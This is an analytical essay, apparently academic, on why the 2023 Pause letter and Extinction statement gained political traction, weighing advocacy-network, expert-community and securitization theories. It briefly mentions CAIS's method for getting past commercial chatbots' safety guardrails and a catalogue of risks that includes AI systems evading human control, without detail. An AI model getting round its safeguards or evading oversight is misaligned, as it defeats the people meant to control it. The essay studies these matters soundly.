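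Carpenter and several co-authors then held focus groups with practitioners to learn how gatekeepers choose issues, and reported the results in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014). When the practitioners judged particular issues, they talked mostly about the nature of the issue and relations between organizations in the network, and less about the wider political situation or the qualities of whoever was promoting the cause. A cause can therefore fail because it falls between two organizations' areas of work, or because of who its promoters are allied with.

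Autonomous weapons are the closest precedent in AI. Members of a small group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had warned about them since 2004, but other advocacy organizations had almost entirely ignored the call for a ban, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, launched outside the British Parliament the following April. The technology had changed little in those months, but the cause now had a sponsor that diplomats and reporters already knew.

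Killer robots also fit Keck and Sikkink's description far better than extinction does. Campaigners can explain the problem in one sentence: a machine decides to kill a person, and no human is held responsible. A ban would resemble earlier bans on landmines and blinding lasers, so diplomats knew what they would be negotiating.

No gatekeeper such as Human Rights Watch led either of the 2023 statements. Their organizers signed up eminent scientists instead, which was much quicker than persuading a gatekeeper would have been. But while a Turing Award winner can vouch for a warning, a large human rights organization also has offices, members and long experience of holding governments to treaties.

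Within the AI risk network, FLI itself looks rather like a gatekeeper, since it funds smaller groups and has published open letters for years. Carpenter's findings would then explain why FLI could gather signatures so fast, but not why presidents and prime ministers, who are outside the network, took notice.

### The case for FLI and CAIS

The advocacy model's best support comes from what the two organizations did in 2023, because all four tactics are there.

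CAIS practised information politics by turning technical work into material that officials could use. In June, weeks after the one-sentence Extinction statement, Hendrycks and two co-authors published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which supplied much of the causal story missing from the statement. Bliss relies on it when he lists the ways AI might endanger humanity, from biological weapons to systems that evade human control. CAIS's method for getting past the safety guardrails of commercial chatbots was also useful, as a demonstration that a reporter or legislator could follow.

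The Extinction statement was mostly symbolic politics. CAIS put AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, which gave an unfamiliar danger the emotional weight of two familiar ones, three years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Hinton was a symbol too. He had left Google earlier that month so he could speak freely about the dangers of a technology he had helped to invent, and newspapers could tell that story without explaining any computer science.

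FLI had no power over the labs, so it used the Pause letter to seek leverage through governments, asking them to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one. It also used moral leverage by publicly asking companies that advertised their sense of responsibility to prove it.

The letter also contains a clear example of accountability politics. FLI quoted a recent statement in which OpenAI accepted that independent review before training might at some point become important, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic later gave campaigners a stronger statement to hold them to when they signed the Extinction statement. Any of them who then opposed a safety law would have to explain why a risk they had ranked alongside nuclear war needed no regulation.

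On a charitable reading, the two organizations ran a compact version of a classic campaign and completed the first two of Keck and Sikkink's stages in about six months. This reading explains, as Haas's model cannot, why a sentence with almost no technical content had more public success than any research paper. The sentence worked as a symbol, so it didn't need to explain mechanisms.

Bliss writes that the wider movement has already helped to establish new legal mechanisms on AI safety, existential risk and the rights of future generations. However, interviews with advocates are better evidence of how they think than of why a legislature acted. His description of how they think also complicates the advocacy model. The lawyers choose goals and strategies through formal procedures meant to reduce cognitive bias, and their culture values stated uncertainty and friendly dissent, whereas Keck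 and Sikkink's campaigners usually began from outrage at a particular wrong. Bliss found that the lawyers' method is hard to combine with mobilizing a broader movement, presumably because formal rankings of options rarely motivate people to protest.

### No blocked channel

The boomerang pattern starts with people whose government will not listen to them. FLI and CAIS are American organizations, and most of the leading labs are American too. Officials in Washington were willing to meet both organizations, so neither needed foreign allies to reach its own government.

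A defender of the model can answer that blockage is only one of the conditions Keck and Sikkink give for networks to form. Networks also form where activists expect to gain from working across borders, or where conferences bring them together, and FLI had been holding such conferences since 2015. The boomerang is the best-known pattern of influence, but it is not part of the definition of a network.

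AI risk advocates could also be said to represent future generations, who have no channel of their own for influencing governments today. One of Bliss's interviewees said they can't take part "because: no time travel". But the model fits this case only loosely. Argentine families sent Amnesty names and dates, which gave the network much of its credibility. Future people can't send testimony, so advocates' claims about what they want rest on the advocates' own reasoning.

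The strongest reply is that for people alive now outside the United States and China, the useful route does run through other governments and international bodies. An Australian or a Kenyan may have an attentive government, but that government has no authority over a lab in San Francisco. But FLI and CAIS would then be the foreign allies in the boomerang pattern, and it is doubtful that they were acting at anyone's request. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, quotes Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and runs a program for people who make videos about AI safety. He complained that a field without voices like his could not produce solutions that benefit him.

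### Is there a mass movement?

AI safety has few street protesters. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, in a city famous for its demonstrations. PauseAI, an activist group whose volunteers write to and meet their legislators, has small chapters in several countries.

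Many more people worry about AI than act on that worry. In an American poll of April 2023 that Bliss cites, 46 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 percent of people in various later polls were worried about losing control of AI. But in their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. After three years of prominent warnings, public concern had not produced a movement.

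This was partly deliberate. For years, people in AI safety preferred to persuade researchers, executives and officials directly, and feared that publicity would make governments race to build dangerous AI first. Some later regretted this approach. When 17 prominent figures were surveyed around 2024 about the community's mistakes, the main complaints were that it was insular and argued too abstractly.

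Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would be a mistake. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and most voters' vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. He also expects any coalition built around data centers and child safety to drop the issue of extinction, because the other two are what attract supporters. Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organized constituencies will decide what the law contains. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, would welcome anybody worried about their children or a local data center and raise the risk of extinction with them later.

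In its one reported attempt to move in Sherman's direction, CAIS hired him as director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism have not produced comparable violence against oil executives. Still, the episode gives a cautious organization another reason to stay with letters and briefings.

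Keck and Sikkink's model doesn't require a mass membership, and many of the networks they studied consisted of small professional groups. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) reports that human rights advocates have moved even further in this direction. They now often avoid public campaigns and work informally with independent experts on UN bodies, many of whom they knew before those experts took their posts. FLI and CAIS look fairly normal by this standard. Lacking a movement mostly limits their leverage. Argentina's critics could threaten it with a substantial loss of money, but an organization with 33,000 online signatures and no bloc of voters has little way to put pressure on a senator.

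AI safety had a network by 2023 but still had no mass movement in the spring of 2026, although some of its most inward-looking members had begun to want one. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who had long treated persuading the general public as a distraction, turned to public outreach. Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest, and in February 2026 the two met Senator Bernie Sanders. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions largely decide what happens when the public does not much care about an issue. This explains both the early success and the later unease. FLI and CAIS could get far in 2023 by persuading a few important people, but they could lose that influence if those people changed their minds or their jobs.

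### Company heads among the signatories

The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are the hardest fact to fit into this model. Keck and Sikkink put companies in a separate category because companies have instrumental goals, and in most of their cases the target was a company or a government. Amnesty's report on Argentina, for example, targeted the military government, and no Argentine general signed it. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, as saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

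Advocacy networks have become more mixed since 1998, and Hall and colleagues count businesses, private law firms and celebrities among the actors who now take part. They note that celebrities often reach the US Congress more easily than nongovernmental organizations do, because of their fame rather than their expertise. This would cover Musk's role in the Pause letter. Hall and colleagues also warn that celebrities do not necessarily help the causes they represent.

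The other reply treats the signatures as a concession from the target. A government that signs a human rights treaty insincerely still exposes itself to accountability politics, and so does a chief executive who signs a statement about extinction. This reply is better, but it works only if someone later holds the signatories to the statement. It also leaves the executives' motives open. If they shared the network's principles, they should have been willing to give something up for them, yet their companies did not pause. This is consistent with instrumental motives, but a sincere executive might also have continued, believing that rivals would not stop.

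### How long campaign influence should last

In Keck and Sikkink's account, officials act because campaigners press them, so a network's influence should last only while it keeps mobilizing. Haas, by contrast, expects experts' influence to survive inside institutions after the experts stop speaking up.

Mobilizing supporters has become easier. Hall and colleagues describe digital organizations that can launch a petition quickly and see which messages their members respond to. Critics call this "clicktivism" and doubt that easy online actions put pressure on decision makers, although Hall and colleagues also cite evidence that such actions can help a movement grow quickly. Under the advocacy network model, a network that wants to keep its influence must keep campaigning, as FLI did with its later coalitions in 2025 and 2026. A single famous letter with no follow-up should have little influence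 within a couple of years.

Specific commitments already made should help a network between bursts of attention. Campaigners can check whether a government has set up a promised regulator or a company has tested a model before release. The Extinction statement only ranks a risk, so it contains nothing comparable for them to check.

An advocacy network relies on the leverage of others, so it also needs other allies or forums to turn to when a government stops listening. Argentina's critics depended on the Carter administration, and President Reagan, who took office in 1981, was much friendlier to the junta. By then the critics also had the findings of the Inter-American Commission, which no American president could withdraw. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots spent nearly a decade on talks in Geneva under a weapons convention whose members decide by consensus, so one or two states could block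 a treaty. Supporters of new rules then also raised the issue in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 votes in favor. The resolution did not ban the weapons, but it kept them on the international agenda after the Geneva talks had stalled.

For FLI and CAIS, the equivalent venues would be American state legislatures, the European Union, the courts and the United Nations. FLI had some experience with this approach, having advised Costa Rica on its 2023 autonomous weapons conference. Campaigners won the landmine ban in a similar way, by partnering with a smaller state willing to host talks. If Washington lost interest in extinction risk, under the advocacy model one would expect the same organizations to take the same warning to other venues and quote the old promises there.

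## Functional actors: influence on how a threat is treated

A government can hand the same danger to a product regulator, a spy agency or an emergency session of parliament. Its choice affects how much money and secrecy the response gets, and which outsiders officials want to hear from. Haas, like Keck and Sikkink, explains how outsiders get officials to act on a problem. The Copenhagen School explains how a problem becomes a matter of security, and what extra measures governments can then take.

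### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a securitizing actor, often a head of government, makes a "securitizing move" by declaring that something will not survive unless people act at once. The thing said to be in danger, called the referent object, can be a state, an ecosystem or a people's identity. If the audience accepts the declaration, the securitizing actor can take extraordinary measures that would normally be against the rules.

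*Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter from E-International Relations, uses France's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 as an example. President François Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists who threatened the whole world. He ordered border controls, increased French strikes in Syria, and imposed a state of emergency that gave the security forces controversial powers. Securitization theorists accept that the attacks happened and that the attackers were dangerous, but they argue that by calling the attacks an act of war, Hollande made acceptable a response that people would otherwise have rejected. The size of the danger did not determine that response, since terrorists had killed more people in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s.

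The theory treats a securitizing move as a speech act, a statement that is itself an action, like a promise. A short warning such as the Extinction statement can therefore matter a great deal even if it contains no new information.

The Copenhagen School also gives more reason to be wary of success than the other two models. Wæver worried that governments would use the language of security to escape democratic control, and he generally preferred "desecuritization", the return of an issue to ordinary politics. Someone who persuades a government that AI is an emergency may get a safety rule, but may also get unwanted secrecy or surveillance.

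The 1998 book gives conflicting answers about when securitization has succeeded, as Floyd (2016) found in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*. In one passage, success requires emergency action that breaks free of rules. In another, nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, as long as somebody has argued that the threat is existential. A few pages later, the audience decides whether securitization has succeeded.

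Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, proposed a simpler test. Someone identifies a threat that justifies a response. That person, or somebody acting on their instructions, then changes what they do and cites the threat as the reason. Floyd dropped the audience and the requirement that the threat be existential because democracies now deal with many threats through ordinary laws and agencies, and she thought it arbitrary for scholars to tell officials that this doesn't count as security.

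The two tests can give opposite results for AI. Suppose a prime minister responds to a warning about extinction by setting up a research institute. This is not successful securitization by the strictest reading of the 1998 book, because governments routinely set up research institutes. It is successful by Floyd's test if the prime minister has identified AI as a threat and uses that threat to justify the institute.

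### The functional actor in the 1998 book

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde divide security into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. They define a functional actor as one who affects the dynamics of a sector and "significantly influences decisions in the field of security", but is neither the referent object nor the one who calls for security on its behalf.

Most of the examples of functional actors are in the chapter on the military sector. They include armies, defense bureaucracies, mercenaries, assassins and, most notably, the arms industry. In the environmental sector, the functional actors are companies whose activity harms ecosystems, along with organizations that try to protect nature. In the economic sector, they are firms, states and intergovernmental organizations, which can ruin or rescue a poor country's economy. The chapters on the societal and political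 sectors do not use the term "functional actor". The societal chapter describes the media as an important actor that helps define who is in conflict with whom, but does not classify them as a particular kind of actor.

Textbooks have since given the term a simpler meaning. E-International Relations defines functional actors as those that can influence security debates but lack the power to move an issue above ordinary politics, such as the media, academics, nongovernmental organizations and think tanks. FLI and CAIS clearly belong on that list. But this definition depends on how much power an actor has, while the original depends on what the actor says. CAIS had little power, so it is a functional actor by the textbook definition, but not by the original one, because it publicly called for the protection of humanity.

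### A category without a function of its own

*Securitisation and the function of functional actors* (Floyd, 2020) was, to Floyd's knowledge, the first conceptual study of functional actors. Floyd notes that the category's inventors had not developed it in the twenty-odd years since their book. Wæver had written in 2003 that functional actors "are not involved in securitisation", which is hard to reconcile with their significant influence on security decisions. Buzan told Floyd in an email exchange in autumn 2018 that the term was "pulled out of the air" while the inventors were writing the book.

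Her main objection is that the category is mostly redundant. The Copenhagen School sorts all its actors by the function they perform in securitization. A separate category of functional actors is therefore useful only if its members do something no other actor does, and most of the examples from 1998 do not.

Armies and other agencies of force carry out the extraordinary measures, so they are executors of securitization. Arms companies try to convince governments that there is a threat, sometimes to sell weapons and sometimes because they believe it. Floyd calls them securitization requesters, because they ask somebody more powerful to act. Environmental organizations make a similar request when they press states to join a very demanding climate treaty. Polluting companies are what Floyd calls threateners, the actors at the source of the danger, whether or not they intend harm. Firms and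 intergovernmental organizations in the economic sector are sometimes threateners, and sometimes they declare the threat or carry out the response.

Floyd found one exception, a passage on the environment that refers to "veto and other functional actors", meaning those who oppose a securitization by contesting or ignoring it. Unlike permanent members of the UN Security Council, these actors need no formal veto. Opposing a securitization is a separate function, but securitization scholars had already assigned it to the audience, whose acceptance they had come to regard as decisive.

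She therefore had to show that the scholars were using the word "audience" too loosely. In ordinary English, an audience is the people a speaker addresses. Wæver once described a securitizing speech act as partly a threat and partly a promise. If he is right, the act can address only the threatener, whom the speaker warns off, and the referent object, whom the speaker promises to protect. A politician who promises to protect Italians from a foreign army is not addressing a professor in Norway, even if the professor reads the speech and objects.

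Floyd also doubts that the audience decides anything. In the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, many people in the affected parts of West Africa denied the danger or feared the health workers, and some attacked burial teams. The emergency measures continued despite this resistance. Mass protest can sometimes stop a government in a democracy, but Floyd thinks scholars treated the audience as decisive largely because they wanted security policy to be democratic.

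In Floyd's repaired version, audience members support or oppose a securitization on their own behalf, while functional actors do so on behalf of others. Requesters try to get a securitization started, whereas functional actors endorse or oppose one that is already under way. The same organization can do both. For example, an arms company may ask a government to treat a neighboring country as a threat and later defend the resulting war. Floyd calls those who try to stop a securitization before it begins "securitization pre-emptors".

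Floyd also requires functional actors to speak up. A government may treat an arms industry leniently because it needs the exports, but if the industry has said nothing, it is only a factor in the government's decision. Floyd writes that "factors are not (functional) actors". A donor who gives money but says nothing would therefore not be a functional actor.

### Five roles, one of them for experts

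Floyd divides functional actors into five roles according to what gives them influence.

| Role | Source of influence | Some of Floyd's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Control over what the public hears, and how | News outlets, social media companies, academic journals |
| Legitimater or delegitimater | A widespread belief that a measure needs this actor's consent | Parliaments, foreign leaders, people whom a measure affects most |
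| Epistemic community | A reputation for objective knowledge | Academics, think tanks, the UN's climate panel |
| Rebel | Protest by ordinary people | Britons who marched against Donald Trump's policies in 2018 |
| Champion | Fame or personal standing | Al Gore on climate change |

Floyd uses "gatekeepers" mainly for the media, while Carpenter uses it for those who decide which causes an advocacy network takes up. When thousands of Latin American migrants walked toward the US border in 2018, Fox News endorsed the securitization, mostly reporting favorably on President Trump's claim that they were a security threat. The Guardian opposed it, describing individual migrants' hardships and arguing that Trump was wrong.

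Parliaments are unusual among legitimaters because they can have a formal veto. In 2013, British members of parliament declined to support military intervention in Syria after the chemical attacks, partly because the earlier intervention in Libya had gone badly. Most other functional actors can only try to persuade. A champion such as Gore uses scientific findings without producing any. Floyd says that Gore first requested the securitization of climate change and later endorsed it.

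With the third role, Haas's experts become one of five kinds of functional actor. Their knowledge is a source of influence alongside publicity, consent, protest and fame, any of which can outweigh it; a parliament can reject a measure that every scientist in the country supports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, supported some efforts to treat climate change as a matter of human security, which Floyd gives as an example of successful endorsement.

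However, Floyd's concept of an epistemic community is much looser than Haas's. She does not cite him or apply his four tests, and she includes nongovernmental organizations and businesses with relevant knowledge. She also doesn't require the experts to agree, so one epistemic community could support a securitization while another opposes it. Her main criterion is that people perceive the experts as bringing objective knowledge, even if some of them are presenting an industry's interests as science.

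The two models also differ in timing. Haas's experts are most useful at the start, while leaders are still uncertain. In Floyd's scheme, experts who raise the alarm at that stage are requesters, and they become functional actors only after a government has responded. Her concept of functional actors therefore absorbs only part of Haas's model, leaving out the earlier stage in which experts explain a problem to confused officials.

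Floyd's scheme also explains less than Haas's model, because she leaves it to future research to establish the conditions under which functional actors succeed. Her scheme therefore provides terms for describing what FLI and CAIS did, but little reason to expect that a government would listen to them rather than to their critics.

### Sorting the actors of 2023

The original definition of a functional actor rules out FLI as well as CAIS, since both called for humanity's protection. Each made only part of a securitizing move. CAIS named a referent object and a threat to its existence, but no particular measure. FLI was vaguer about the threat, but it wanted a government moratorium if the companies refused to stop, which would have been an extraordinary measure.

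Floyd's term "requester" fits FLI and CAIS better than "securitizing actor" because neither organization could order a halt, so they needed somebody else to act. The political scientist Juha Vuori, whose work Floyd draws on, argued in 2008 that people without official authority can use the language of security to put an issue on decision makers' agenda if they have enough social capital. FLI and CAIS got most of their social capital from their signatories.

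This is the best case for the security model. The model explains why CAIS could get so far with one sentence, since one sentence is enough to ask a government to treat something as a threat to survival. It also explains the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, for which governments already accept exceptional powers. Finally, it explains why wording and access were easier to win than a pause. Officials can agree that a danger is serious and still decide what to do about it, because the organization making the request has no authority over the response.

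The main actors can be sorted as follows.

| Actor in 2023 | Closest fit in the 1998 book | Closest fit in Floyd's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| FLI and CAIS | Securitizing actors | Requesters, perhaps functional actors later |
| Scientists who signed | Securitizing actors | Requesters, then an epistemic community |
| Celebrity signatories, such as Musk | Securitizing actors | Requesters, then champions |
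| AI companies | Functional actors, like polluting firms | Threateners, though some of their heads were also requesters |
| The press | Unclear | Gatekeepers |
| Critics of the extinction warning | Veto actors | Pre-emptors, then functional actors |
| Leaders who repeated the warning | Securitizing actors | Securitizing actors |

The AI companies match the 1998 examples better than FLI and CAIS do. Like a chemical company that pollutes a river, they affect the danger through their ordinary business. They also sell to governments, as arms companies do. In Floyd's terms, FLI's letter was a warning to threateners, since FLI was telling the labs to stop. The Extinction statement is stranger, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a request for protection from something their own companies were building. Floyd allows one person to hold several roles, but none of her examples includes a threatener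 who signs the request.

The press is also hard to classify before a securitization begins. An editor who put the Extinction statement on the front page helped CAIS make its request, while the Los Angeles Times may have weakened that request by asking in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Floyd reserves the role of gatekeeper for a later stage, but newspapers decide from the beginning what the public hears.

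Her distinction between requesters and functional actors depends on knowing when securitization began, and for AI there is no obvious date. In the United States, a national securitization began well before 2023. In 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it and the president, presented AI as part of a contest with China, with the United States as the referent object. FLI implicitly opposed this treatment of AI when it called on every lab to stop, since a country that thinks it is in a race does not want to pause. The same letter could therefore have made FLI both a functional actor in the national securitization of AI and a requester of a global one.

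The second, more serious difficulty is that Floyd's account leaves no functional actors if the referent object is humanity. Floyd says that functional actors speak on behalf of others, and that academics who belong to the referent object are part of the audience. Everyone belongs to humanity, including Tegmark, Hendrycks and every critic of their statements, so no one can speak about its survival purely on behalf of other people.

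Floyd doesn't discuss this case, but she uses the example of Gore, who she says acted to protect future generations. By the same reasoning, FLI and CAIS could be functional actors if they speak for people who are not yet born, as Bliss's existential advocates say they do. The category also applies without difficulty once a government protects its own citizens, because foreigners can then object on those citizens' behalf. It is least useful for the claim that made the 2023 statements famous, that AI endangers everyone.

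### Who speaks for humanity?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts by government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and news outlets. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had only 383.

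They use the counts to distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security matter. In threat-based securitization, the speaker identifies a direct danger, often a hostile country, and calls for urgent and exceptional measures. In risk-based securitization, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins. The second kind is closer to ordinary regulation, although it still treats the issue as a security matter.

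Two government documents illustrate the difference. Regulation accounted for about 20 percent of the coded passages in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and about 3 percent in the National Security Commission's report of 2019. Militarization accounted for under 2 percent in the order and about 11 percent in the report, which mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute these differences mainly to the institutions' different jobs. They also note that most threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term and most risk-based ones from Biden's, but consider this evidence inconclusive.

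Most of the technical and scientific texts treat humanity as the referent object, which makes them attempts at macrosecuritization, or securitization on a global scale. Three statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, warn of catastrophe but mostly recommend research and international governance, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify them as risk-based. They classify the Extinction statement as threat-based because CAIS named an existential threat, called for urgent action and compared AI with dangers such as nuclear war that have led to exceptional measures.

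That reading is open to doubt. CAIS's sentence uses "risk" or "risks" twice and never uses "threat". It calls for mitigation, a term from risk management, and identifies no adversary. By the indicators that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use for the rest of their texts, it could almost as easily be classed as risk-based. Their case depends on the word "extinction" and the mention of nuclear war. A reader can respond to those by demanding emergency powers or better safety tests, so CAIS left governments free to decide what kind of problem AI was.

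Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also reverse the usual labels by describing scientists and technical experts as the securitizing actors, who use their expertise to engage "functional actors such as national governments and multilateral organizations". In textbook securitization theory, governments declare threats and experts influence them from outside.

The reversal makes sense because no political authority can act for humanity as a whole, so somebody else has to declare that humanity is in danger. A government that can regulate AI companies but has not joined in the declaration fits the original definition of a functional actor, because it strongly affects what happens but is neither the referent object nor the one calling for that object's protection.

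But the reversal separates declaring a threat from the power that normally comes with it. In the 1998 book, an audience gives a securitizing actor permission to break rules, but no audience could give CAIS permission to shut down a lab. If scientists are the securitizing actors, then functional actors, previously a minor category, include everyone with the power to act on the threat. Floyd's terms avoid this problem because the scientists only make a request, and a leader who accepts it becomes the securitizing actor. Von der Leyen did this when she repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament. Until then, the Commission could have been a functional actor in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's sense.

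Their study measures how people talk about AI, so it cannot show that CAIS's sentence changed what any government did. It also does not discuss the Pause letter. Both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which is concerned with the same kind of danger as FLI and CAIS, but they would rather see governments manage AI through conventional policy and don't conclude that more alarm would help. They point out that many proposed rules need no securitization. For example, Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, and drug and aircraft makers already have similar duties.

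### When governments redefine the threat

Neither Floyd nor the 1998 book, as she describes it, predicts how long a functional actor's influence will last, but a prediction can be inferred from the theory. Requesters and functional actors have no authority to order security measures, so their influence depends on a government continuing to see the danger roughly as they do. If officials decide that the danger is a different one, they have less reason to listen to the people who described the first, even if they keep spending heavily on AI security.

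The most likely change in framing is from a danger to humanity to a danger from a rival country. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, explain why the Copenhagen School had expected most securitization to happen at the middle level of world politics, among states and similar groups. Such groups can easily present one another as threats. Finding an audience for a threat to the whole world is much harder, because no community thinks of itself as humanity the way the French think of themselves as French, and humanity has no foreigners to define itself against, as states do.

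Nathan Sears developed this into a theory of failure in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarize it, great powers may reach a consensus on protecting humanity when the danger is framed mainly as a threat to humanity. When it is framed mainly as a threat to national security, rivalry leads each to put its own power ahead of everyone's survival. Sears considered this the main reason earlier attempts at macrosecuritization failed.

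According to *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has succeeded so far. Governments have signed treaties on both, so this is a demanding standard for success. The record is still discouraging for anyone who wants governments to treat AI as a threat to humanity, since there is physical evidence for both of those dangers but not for extinction from AI.

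Scholars disagree about the cause of these failures. If Sears is right, better relations between the United States and China could revive a global warning about AI. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization* instead attributes the failures to modern ideas about time. People who warn of extinction say that humanity's time may run out, while modern societies and the system of sovereign states assume an indefinite future. Better US-China relations would not change that assumption.

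A third explanation is habit. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) argues that the routines of nuclear deterrence give states "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are, so states keep those routines despite the danger. Governments could come to depend on military AI in the same way. A warning would then be most likely to work before the routines form, which is an argument for having issued the 2023 statements quickly.

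*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to ask why states adopted the atomic bomb and then kept it. The author's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, attributes this partly to disagreement, when the bomb was invented, about whether it was an existential threat. The author thinks the same may be true of AI. If so, governments could lose interest in protecting humanity even without any rivalry, because enough people doubt that humanity is in danger.

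The 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, redefined the danger of AI as the risk that China would be first to develop AI as capable as people. It recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop such AI faster. A legislator who accepts this recommendation still believes that AI is extremely powerful and that the government must act urgently, which FLI and CAIS had helped to persuade people of, but supports the opposite of a pause.

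A national framing can still serve the original aim. The United States ended its biological weapons program to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons, and states negotiated a ban only later. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that AI could follow the same path. A government might make companies protect their models from Chinese spies, which would also keep the models from terrorists. To protect its own citizens, it might require safeguards against the use of models to design biological weapons, and people in other countries would be safer too. Whether this happens depends more on which danger a government names and what it does about that danger than on whom it says it is protecting.

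Influence could also fade if AI becomes an ordinary subject of regulation, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells hope it will. Officials would then consult the companies, consumer groups and lawyers who take part in any regulatory dispute, and organizations that had described an emergency would lose their special standing. Some of their proposals might survive as routine rules. This could look much like a loss of influence through rivalry, except that the rules would still restrain the companies.

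Unlike the other two models, the security model predicts that AI risk organizations would lose influence if governments changed their minds about the threat. Neither the fresh campaigns that Keck and Sikkink describe nor the institutional posts that Haas describes would be enough to preserve it. Campaigners would be raising a concern that officials no longer shared, and experts might keep their posts but receive new orders. A government institute founded to study loss of control over AI could keep its staff and budget while its ministers told it to concentrate on foreign rivals and criminals.

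## Did the warnings rest on knowledge that experts share?

Only Haas's model requires experts to agree about what causes a danger and how to judge the evidence for it. Shared values are enough for an advocacy network, and an accepting audience is enough for a securitization. Deep disagreement among AI researchers would therefore be strong evidence against Haas's model as an explanation of the events of 2023, but not against the other two. Agreement would not refute the other two either, because a campaigner or a prime minister can also rely on sound science.

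### What AI researchers believed

The best evidence about the whole discipline comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, conducted in October 2023, five months after the Extinction statement. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The results show what researchers thought at about that time, but they came out in January 2024, too late to have influenced the first leaders who took up the warnings.

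The most quoted question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that reused the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

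AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
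| Response rate | About 15 percent | 10 percent |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Mean probability | 16.2 percent | 18.3 percent |
| Share giving at least 10 percent | 37.8 to 51.4 percent, depending on the wording | 51 percent, all wordings combined |
| Year with even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
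| Year with even odds that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | 2098 |

The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a fairly small share change their minds. In 2024, a quarter of the respondents gave a probability of 25 percent or more, and about half gave less than 10 percent.

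Even these figures are easy to overstate. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, described the median view as roughly a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all". AI Impacts had also asked about disempowerment, and a respondent might think it quite likely that people will permanently lose control of their future but survive. CAIS's statement mentions only extinction, so the survey probably makes support for the statement's exact claim look stronger than it was.

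Many of the AI researchers surveyed seem to be unsure, rather than confident in opposite directions. In 2023, 68.3 percent of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. This uncertainty helps the case for government precautions, but Haas's model requires experts to share more than uncertainty.

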